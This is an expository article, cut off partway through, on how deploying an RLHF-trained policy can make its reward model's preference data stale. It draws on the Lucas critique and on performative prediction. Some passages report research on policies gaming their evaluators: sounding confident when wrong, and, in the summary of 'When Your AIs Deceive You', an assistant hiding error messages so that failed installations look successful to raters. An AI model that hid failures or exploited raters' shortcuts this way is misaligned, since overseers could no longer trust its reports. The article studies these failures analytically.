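# How deploying an AI policy can invalidate the data behind its reward model

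## Reward models and the data they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model, by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers fit it to past human judgements and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

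An AI system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its outputs. Training on the reward model's scores changes the policy, and once the changed policy is in public use, people may ask it for different things and judge its answers differently. The reward model, however, learned from judgements made before these changes. Economists encountered a similar problem, known as the Lucas critique, when government policy altered the behaviour their models described. How much this harms a reward model depends on what the old judgements contain and which part of them is no longer true.

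### From a choice between two answers to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions. The researchers first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired raters. The resulting models then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a rater ranked each set. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one comparison, made up of the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

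To get from choices to scores, developers assume a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

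Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same number to every score leaves the result unchanged. A score therefore does not measure quality on an absolute scale. The labels are also relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to raise, on average over its own outputs, the quantity

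$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An answer that the new policy makes ten times as probable as the old one did costs $2.3\beta$ points, so it has to earn at least that much extra score to be worth producing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in the words of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), added the penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its origin, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the reason that matters most here: it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Without it, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems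 and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report, language models often end up producing nonsense. The penalty restrains outputs only. It does nothing to hold users' requests or raters' standards in place.

### What a comparison records

Each comparison records which of an earlier policy's answers a particular person preferred, for a request that someone made at that time. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors made these choices, following instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most requests came from customers experimenting on OpenAI's website, many of whom had come off a waiting list that began with the company's employees.

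In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the preferences of the others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training set. The drop is small, but both groups were doing the same job in the same period, so the test provides little evidence of how people would judge a different assistant a year later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that judgements also vary with expertise, fatigue and interface design.

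The probability of drawing a given comparison is a product:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) factors the data into requests from users, answers from the policy and verdicts from an evaluator, meaning any person or model that judges outputs. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

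### Input shift, output shift and judgement shift

Suppose a company builds a writing assistant and hires raters to compare its drafts. In the early version, confident drafts are usually correct, because the model hedges mostly on topics where it is often wrong. The raters don't have time to check every fact, so they treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. They mark drafts down for mistakes they notice, but few confident drafts contain any. The reward model learns to give confident drafts high scores.

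The raters' shortcut is realistic. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer in either an assertive or a cautious style, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues could not tell which drove the other. All the reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also preferred direct but incorrect answers to ones that expressed uncertainty. This preference is not inevitable. Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

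**Input shift** is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of requests. The assistant sounds authoritative, so people who used it to polish emails start bringing it legal letters and medical questions. The old comparisons contain hardly any of these requests, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other kinds to predict how a rater would judge the responses.

**Output shift** is a change in $\pi(y \mid x)$, the distribution of the policy's answers to a given request. For example, training on the reward model's score can teach a policy to sound confident about everything, including what it gets wrong. If the reward model's training data rarely paired a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one, the reward model may favour the wrong answer, even though a rater who spotted the mistake would reject it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the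 reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs behind its training data and on those of the optimised policy.

**Judgement shift** is a change in $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. For example, readers whom the assistant has embarrassed a few times stop trusting its tone and come to prefer drafts that mark uncertain claims. To distinguish this from the other shifts, we can imagine showing today's readers an old request with its original pair of drafts. If they would choose differently from the earlier readers, judgement has shifted.

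Researchers can shift the requests, the answers or the judgements separately. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) changed the requests by moving from Reddit posts to news articles while keeping the same raters. In a separate test, it changed the answers by using one language model before and after preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy when the requests, the answers or both shifted. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) changed the judgements by building a dataset in which labels follow a helpfulness rating before a certain date and a safety rating after it. As the share of reversed preferences grew, training that ignored the dates failed to learn the current preferences.

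*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models behind Meta's social chat characters. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its newest batch of comparisons, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Guessing would give 50%. A model trained on data up to late December reached 74.2% on the December batch.

The December model also scored 74.2% on the September batch. A single set of scores could therefore fit both old and new choices, which would be hard if raters had reversed their opinions about similar conversations. Meta had also kept its rating guidelines nearly constant, so new requests and new outputs are more likely causes than a change in raters' opinions. This isn't certain, because a large model may infer from a conversation which period it comes from and score it accordingly.

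### What new labels on old outputs repair

Asking people to judge the stored pairs again is the cheapest way to collect new judgements when the old ones go stale, but it repairs only some of the damage to the data.

| Shift | What changes | In the writing assistant | Effect of relabelling the old pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | $P(x)$ | Legal letters replace emails | None, as the old pairs contain few legal letters |
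| Output shift | $\pi(y \mid x)$ | Wrong drafts now sound confident too | None, as the old pairs contain few such drafts |
| Judgement shift | $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ | Readers stop trusting tone | Corrects the labels for the kinds of request and draft in the old pairs |

Even the new labels in the last row are less useful than they seem. In the old pairs, the confident draft was usually also the correct one. Today's readers would reverse the choices where tone was a draft's only advantage, but in the other pairs they would still choose the confident draft, this time on its merits. A reward model trained on the new labels could therefore learn to reward confidence again.

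Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new labels. They keep the old comparisons and weight each one by the probability that the new policy would produce those two answers, divided by the probability under the old policy. The method assumes that the requests and how people choose between answers have not changed, so those terms cancel in the ratio and the method corrects only for output shift. It also needs some old pairs that resemble the new outputs. If a few comparisons have very large weights, the estimate becomes unreliable, and the error bound in the paper grows with the largest weight.

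In their analysis, output shift and judgement shift do harm for different reasons. Output shift does harm because real reward models only approximate the raters' preferences, and the best approximation on the old outputs is not the best one on the new. A model that could represent those preferences exactly, given unlimited data, would score both old and new outputs correctly. Even that model would be wrong under judgement shift wherever readers have changed their minds, and more old data would only fit it more closely to preferences they no longer hold.

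Collecting fresh comparisons of current outputs, on current requests, by current evaluators, addresses changes in all three at once. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result: more preference data improves the fit on the training distribution, while data closer to the new policy's outputs reduces the mismatch. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) recommended gathering feedback in parallel with training, so that users can correct loopholes as the policy finds them. Meta collected comparisons weekly for its Llama 2 chat models, using outputs from the latest version of the policy before each new round of tuning, because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" otherwise. But such data is expensive. Lambert describes a small contract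 for it as costing around half a million dollars and running for about six weeks.

### Drift from the policy, drift from outside, and plain error

The policy causes output shift by definition, but shifts in requests and judgements may come from the policy or from something else. Readers may distrust confident prose because the writing assistant misled them, or because newspapers have run many stories about another company's chatbot. Judgements may also change because the company has replaced its raters with professional editors. Requests for essays rise in exam season whatever the policy does. *Right Now, Wrong Then* covers such outside causes, naming demographic change and external events as possible sources of shifting preferences.

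Outside drift would have happened even if the company had never released the new policy. Drift that the policy causes may return in a different form with each new version, and it can also damage the data meant to correct it. Casper and colleagues describe how features that a reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while features that it underrates disappear. For example, once the writing assistant stops producing hesitant drafts, raters can no longer prefer them.

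A reward model can also be wrong from the start, before anything has drifted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on answers that differed in some feature of style. The models favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than the judges did, which was an error in modelling human preferences. They favoured agreeable answers about as often as the judges did, reproducing a human weakness. Checking the models against the original raters would expose the first fault, but exposing the second requires an independent test of whether the answers are any good. Either fault may be noticed only after release, when a developer can easily mistake it for drift.

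Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization* also gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the regularity is that high-scoring answers tend to be good, and training the policy on the score can weaken it.

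The link between a reward model's score and true quality can break without anyone changing their behaviour. Optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates, so the score can rise while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens even when no person is involved. Leike and colleagues discuss an agent that kept gaining score from a reward model that nobody was updating, while its results in an Atari game collapsed. A change in human behaviour instead affects the true quality that the score is meant to track, because the reader now judges the same draft for the same request differently.

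## Lucas's argument and its application to reward models

Readers who judge the same draft differently after a new release have usually learned something about how the new assistant writes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this kind of learning to explain why governments could not use the large statistical models of the time to predict the effects of a new policy rule. Those models described how households and firms had behaved under the old rule, and that behaviour depended partly on what they expected the government to do.

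### The argument, premise by premise

Economists of the period modelled an economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t).$$

$y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, including output, prices and employment. $x_t$ contains outside influences such as tax rates and government spending, and $e_t$ is a random shock. Economists base the form of $F$ on theory and estimate the numbers $\theta$ from past data. To evaluate a proposed government policy, they put its values of $x$ into the fitted equation, simulate the future and compare the result with those of alternative policies.

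The comparison is valid only if $\theta$ stays the same whatever the government does with $x$. Lucas thought that economic theory gave no reason to expect this. The equations in $F$ describe decisions about how much to consume, invest or produce, and sensible decisions depend on what people expect to happen. A firm buying a machine has to guess at future taxes, so an estimate of $\theta$ from its past purchases reflects that guess. If the government starts setting taxes by another rule and the firm finds out, the firm guesses differently and $\theta$ changes.

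Lucas therefore replaced the fixed numbers with a function. If $\lambda$ stands for the parameters of the government's rule, then

$$y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), e_t\big).$$

A new rule now has two effects: $x$ takes different values, and people respond differently to any given value of $x$. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." A quantity that keeps its value when $\lambda$ changes is a policy-invariant parameter. (Machine learning has a relative of $\theta(\lambda)$ in the distribution map, which gives the data that each deployed model brings about.)

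His simplest example is a household that spends a fixed share of its long-run income. The household can't observe that income, so it estimates it from past income, and an economist who watches for long enough will find a formula that predicts its spending from the same data. If the government then announces a permanent yearly payment, the household raises its spending by the full amount at once because it knows the money will keep coming. The fitted formula treats the first payment as mostly temporary. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past income that shrink by 30% a year (illustrative values chosen here), it predicts about a third of the true first-year response.

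### Good forecasts under the old rule

Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, and he expected them to improve. But he argued that this success is no evidence that they can predict the effects of a policy rule nobody has tried. While the rule stays the same, a fitted equation captures the effects of people's expectations without anyone having to understand them. Even if $\theta$ drifts a little each quarter, forecasters who keep re-estimating it will make only small errors about the next quarter, though the possible error grows without limit as they forecast further ahead.

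A reward model's equivalent of a forecasting record is its validation accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) both warn that high accuracy on old comparisons does not rule out a large reward-model generalization gap.

Benchmark accuracy is still useful in some settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted how well a reward model does in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For RLHF, it found that the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, in RLHF, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 data correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the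 policy, while accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better predictor.

Lucas's distinction may explain part of this difference. Best-of-N sampling picks among the existing policy's answers, so it resembles forecasting under the present rule, whereas RLHF changes the rule. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measured quality mainly with another reward model that stayed fixed, so nobody's judgement could adapt. Its result therefore concerns the shift in the policy's outputs. Lucas's argument adds a further source of error, because people's judgement may change in response to the policy.

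### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends on new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of such measures by treating every tax change as permanent. But governments wanted a temporary credit that would persuade firms to bring purchases forward during a slump.

Suppose a machine costs \$100. Lucas used annual rates of 14% for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation. (The dollar amounts are an illustration and leave out the tax on profits, which does not affect the ratios.) Without the tax credit, a firm that buys the machine has spent \$114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital, and owns a machine worth \$85, so the year has cost it \$29.

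A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to \$90, but it also lowers the value of used machines, because anyone can buy a new one at the same discount. The year's cost falls only to \$26.10. If the credit will end next year, the firm still pays \$90, but its used machine will be worth the full \$85 again, so the cost falls to \$17.60. Even in a year without a credit, a firm that expects one soon has a reason to wait, because a machine bought now would lose value when the credit arrives.

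| How the credit behaves | Year's cost, credit off | Year's cost, credit on | Difference | Relative to the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expected, permanent once it arrives | \$29.00 | \$26.10 | \$2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | \$30.70 | \$17.60 | \$13.10 | about 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | \$37.50 | \$17.60 | \$19.90 | about 7 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want changes in proportion to this cost, so the last column also gives the relative effect on investment. In general, the effect is proportional to $1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)$, where $r$ is the cost of capital, $\delta$ is depreciation, $q$ is the chance that a credit is introduced next year if there is none now, and $p$ is the chance that an existing credit continues. Hall and Jorgenson's method assumes $q=0$ and $p=1$.

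Lucas offered these as rough magnitudes. They compare years with and without the credit under a rule that firms already understand, so they do not measure the effect of introducing the rule. They also assume that firms fully adjust their equipment within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat. Still, a firm's response to the same 10% credit can differ several-fold depending on what it expects next year, and data from a period when firms thought tax changes were permanent would not show this.

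### Prices as a signal

The writing assistant's raters are more like the people in another of Lucas's examples, who have to interpret a signal. That example concerns the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had taken the curve to mean that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's model, a supplier sees the price of its own good. That price is the sum of the general price level, with variance $\sigma^2$ around its expected value, and a component specific to the supplier's market, with variance $\tau^2$. Only the specific component is a reason to produce more, but the supplier can't observe the two separately. When the price comes in higher than expected, the best guess is that a share

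$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

of the surprise is specific to its market. The supplier raises output by $\beta$ times that amount. Averaged over all markets, output exceeds its trend by $w\beta(P - \bar P)$, where $P$ is the general price level and $\bar P$ is the level people expected. Inflation that nobody foresaw therefore raises output, because every supplier mistakes some of it for demand for its own product.

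Government policy enters this formula in two places. If the government raises average inflation and people come to expect it, $\bar P$ rises along with $P$ and output does not rise. If the government makes demand more erratic, $\sigma^2$ rises and $w$ falls, so even an unexpected price change affects output less. An economist with data from a period when neither average inflation nor $\sigma^2$ changed would find a stable trade-off between inflation and output, and would be wrong to recommend using it. Lucas expected $\beta$ to be reasonably stable because it reflects factors such as how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later, so it is the closest thing in the model to a policy-invariant parameter.

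### The writing assistant's raters

The formula for $w$ also applies to a rater who infers quality from tone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose draft quality has a variance of 4, and the confidence of a draft's tone equals its quality plus style noise unrelated to quality. If the noise has a variance of 1, the right weight on tone is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, so a draft that sounds one unit more confident is on average 0.8 units better. A reward model trained on this rater's choices learns the same 0.8. If a later policy writes in a less consistent style and the noise variance rises to 4, the right weight falls to $4/(4+4) = 0.5$.

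Suppose instead that the later policy adds 2 units of confidence to every draft but leaves quality and noise unchanged. With a frozen reward model, one that nobody updates as the policy changes, the quality estimate for each draft rises by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ units when it shouldn't rise at all. A rater who has noticed the change subtracts the 2 units before judging, so their estimate stays the same. If the rater has noticed only half of the change, their estimate still rises by 0.8 units.

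Pairwise comparisons can hide this error. A rater comparing two drafts from the new policy discounts both by 1.6, and the discounts cancel because only the difference between the drafts matters. The frozen reward model may therefore still predict such choices well while overrating every draft. The error shows up when a rater who knows which policy wrote which draft compares a new one with an old one. It also affects training, because the reward model gives the policy 1.6 points for adding confidence that readers will learn to ignore.

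A change in the noise, by contrast, can reverse choices between drafts from the same policy. For example, one draft might sound 2 units more confident, while the other is shorter, which is worth 1.3 units to the reader. If the change lowers the weight on confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, the confident draft goes from winning by 1.6 to 1.3 to losing by 1.3 to 1.0. If these units are reward-model points, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability of choosing the confident draft at 57% before the change and 43% after it.

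Something similar happened on the website Freelancer.com when AI made tailored job applications easy to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs there. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding \$26 less. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. They fitted their model of the market only to the earlier data, because the relationship it relied on appeared not to hold in the later data.

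Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and being called back fell by 52% after the site launched its own AI writing tool. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as expected, since employers could not tell the two kinds apart. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole change, but either way employers gave less weight to tailoring once it had become easy to fake.

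### Beliefs and values in a rater's choice

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, have a formal version of the rater's problem. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the installation worked. Their rater scores what is visible by averaging the true value of everything that might lie behind it, weighted by how likely each possibility seems:

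$$\text{score of what the rater sees} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

Here $o$ is what the rater observes, $s$ is what may have happened, $G(s)$ is how good that would be, and $B(s \mid o)$ is how strongly the rater believes $s$ happened after observing $o$. If the rater assumes that clean logs mean things went well, training teaches the policy to hide errors.

The formula separates what the rater wants ($G$) from what the rater believes ($B$). $G$ could be policy-invariant, since a failed installation is equally bad whichever policy caused it. But an attentive rater's $B$ must depend on the policy, because the chance that a clean log conceals a failure depends on how often the policy conceals failures. Lang and colleagues note that a rater might derive the belief partly from assumptions about the policy. They also consider, as an unrealistic extreme, a rater who knows the policy exactly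 and reasons perfectly, and find that this rater's feedback would value the policy correctly on average. Their main results keep $B$ fixed, so they describe a policy exploiting raters who have not adapted and leave open what happens to the old feedback once raters do adapt.

### Two models that fit equally well

If $\theta$ contains both tastes and beliefs, more data from a single policy rule cannot separate them, as Sargent (1975) proved in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*. He compared a theory in which the money supply itself affects output with one in which only the part of it that people failed to predict does.

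A small example, simpler than Sargent's, shows why the data can't decide. Suppose the central bank sets money by the rule $m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + e_t$, so that people expect $0.5\,m_{t-1}$. The theory that only surprises matter might be

$$y_t = 2\,(m_t - 0.5\,m_{t-1}) + u_t,$$

where $y_t$ is output and $u_t$ is an error. Multiplied out, this is $y_t = 2m_t - m_{t-1} + u_t$, which is also a perfectly good equation for the theory that money matters directly. The two theories make the same errors in every period.

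The two theories give opposite advice, however. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent explains that if money affects output directly, the central bank can steady output by reacting to past conditions. If only surprises matter, one predictable rule is as good as another. If the bank raises its rule's coefficient on past money from 0.5 to 0.9, the surprise theory implies $y_t = 2m_t - 1.8\,m_{t-1} + u_t$, while the rival equation stays the same, so data from the new period can distinguish them. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) concludes more generally that evidence from one regime can never establish that a parameter is policy-invariant. His survey also describes a continuing dispute over how much the critique matters in practice.

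Two reward models for the writing assistant can likewise agree on the stored data but disagree after the policy changes. Model A always adds 0.8 points per unit of confident tone, while Model B calculates the weight from the noise in the current policy's tone. All the stored comparisons were collected when the noise variance was 1. At that variance B's weight is also 0.8, so the two models have identical validation accuracy. After the variance rises to 4, A still gives the confident draft a 57% chance of beating the shorter one, while B gives it 43%. B's prediction is right if raters have adapted to the change; otherwise A's is. A standard reward model resembles A because its score $r(x,y)$ takes the request and the answer as inputs, but nothing that describes the policy.

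Real reward models with similar accuracy do disagree on new outputs, though for a simpler reason. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. On Reddit summarisation, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time, and their rankings agreed less as RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point. Human judgements did not change in these experiments. The models had learned different rules that happened to agree on the old outputs, so the change in outputs alone was enough to make them disagree.

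### The critique restated for world models

An AI agent uses a world model to predict the effects of its actions. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, restates the Lucas critique as a claim about such models. Suppose the next state is $G(x, a, e; \theta)$, where $x$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $e$ a shock, and $\theta$ does not change with the policy. A policy rule $\pi$ chooses the action $a = \pi(x)$. A system that has learned $G$ can predict the effect of a new rule $\pi'$ by replacing $\pi(x)$ with $\pi'(x)$. But if it has learned only how states follow one another under the old rule, it has fitted $G$ and $\pi$ together, and its prediction will be off by the difference between $G(x,\pi'(x),e;\theta)$ and $G(x,\pi(x),e;\theta)$.

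Xu tested learned world models on economies simulated with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead. The learned models were accurate in ordinary conditions, but their errors grew up to 40 times larger under extreme shocks. Training the same kinds of model on simulations of rare conditions and alternative policy rules cut the error under a new rule by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where that rule led to unfamiliar conditions. The DSGE models supplied both the additional training data and the correct answers, so the size of the gain depends on people behaving as those models assume.

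Xu explains that this restatement is limited because substituting the new rule works exactly only for quantities that past decisions have already fixed, such as the stock of machines. Anything that depends on people's expectations responds to the whole future course of the rule, so $G$ itself changes. Predicting the new $G$ requires solving again for how people would behave under the new rule, and more data from the old regime cannot replace that step.

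Either situation can arise with reward models. If raters judge each draft by a fixed standard, that standard corresponds to the unchanging $G$. If their verdicts depend on what they believe about the policy, the standard changes with the policy. Economists can at least try to derive the new behaviour from people's goals and constraints, but a developer without a trustworthy model of the raters' beliefs has to collect new ratings.

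Data on how people's behaviour changes might also help. *Economic World Model* (2026) notes that simulated households trained only on snapshots of decisions may match what real households did and still fail to predict how they adjust. Its training objective therefore also compares predicted with observed changes in behaviour. For a reward model, the equivalent data would be the same raters' choices before and after a release.

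### Where the analogy is weaker

Raters do not usually try to foresee anything, so the tax-credit example, which depends entirely on next year's credit, fits them badly. The price example fits better because it requires only a belief about what a signal tends to reflect, which a reader can learn from a few bad experiences. The belief does not have to be accurate. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) models people who learn by a restricted rule, and their beliefs still respond to their surroundings enough to satisfy "a limited notion of the Lucas critique."

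Adaptation may also be slow. Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting how people would respond to a policy change that the government announced and explained. If the government instead made a series of unexplained decisions, he thought people would learn the new policy only gradually, with unpredictable effects. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. Updates to an assistant are closer to the unexplained kind, because a company may announce a new version but is unlikely to tell users how much less they should now rely on a confident tone.

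Until raters adapt, a frozen reward model predicts their choices correctly, but both overrate the more confident drafts by 1.6 units. Slow adaptation keeps the old data valid as a record of what people choose, but it doesn't improve their choices. How quickly evaluators adapt probably depends on what they have at stake. The employers in Cui and colleagues' study reacted within a month, and those who had recently hired in the same field reacted more strongly. But these employers were spending their own money and saw the resulting work, while a hired rater seldom learns whether the legal letter held up.

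An AI judge whose weights and instructions stay fixed does not adapt, so it will not come to distrust a confident policy through experience, as a reader might. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more assertive and measured how far AI judges' verdicts shifted toward that answer. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with a baseline procedure and at most 2 with the most resistant one. A developer can therefore reduce the influence of assertive wording by changing the procedure.

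Lucas's argument also covers only changes in belief. His households want the same things before and after the new rule. But readers of an assistant's prose may grow tired of its style. In that case $G$ has changed as well as $B$, and a correct account of their beliefs would not be enough to update the old comparisons.

Some judgements should not change when the policy does. A sum is right or wrong whatever the policy usually produces, and a rater who can check it does not need to consider the tone. In the formula for $w$, the noise variance is then zero and the weight is 1 under every policy. The policy may still produce sums unlike any in the training data, which is output shift, but the old labels remain true. For many requests, raters can check only part of the response. Someone reading a legal letter can check the names and dates, but may have to take the point of law on trust.

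## Performative prediction and the effect of retraining

When old ratings become outdated, a developer can collect new ones and retrain the reward model. But the retrained model leads to a new policy, and releasing that policy may change the data again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when such a cycle of retraining stabilizes and how good the final model is.

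A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was about. For instance, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

### The distribution map

Let $\theta$ now stand for the parameters of a predictive model. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each $\theta$, the distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that arises once that model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its performative risk is

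$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameters enter twice because they affect both the predictions and the data. Ordinary machine learning assumes that they affect only the predictions.

A model can now be the best in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, so it does at least as well as any alternative when each is scored on the data it would itself produce. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

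$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A developer can check stability after a single deployment by seeing whether retraining on the new data produces the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced.

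Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation, in which each model is the best fit to the data that the previous one brought about:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

If the sequence reaches a stable model, it stays there.

### A biased coin

Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature $X$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is

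$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X,$$

where $\mu$ is the effect of the feature alone and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the response to the forecast. A confident forecast therefore makes itself partly true. Suppose that $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, and that the loss is the squared error.

Without a response to forecasts, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when $X=+1$, so the best static fit is $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying that model raises the frequency of heads to 74%, and retraining on the new tosses gives $\theta = 0.24$. Each further round follows $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$, which gives 0.248 and then 0.2496. The sequence approaches the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap.

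The performative risk works out as $0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.6\,\theta^2$. Its minimum is at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.333$, which retraining never reaches.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X=+1$ | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

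The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. The optimal model exaggerates, but its more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable, and that gain outweighs the error from exaggerating. A developer who deployed the optimal model and then retrained it would see only the exaggeration. Retraining would cut $\theta$ to 0.267, and further rounds would bring it back to 0.25. Retraining achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over the static fit.

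### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data responds to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data with the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance: the smallest average distance by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

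$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

for every pair of models, so that similar models always produce similar data.

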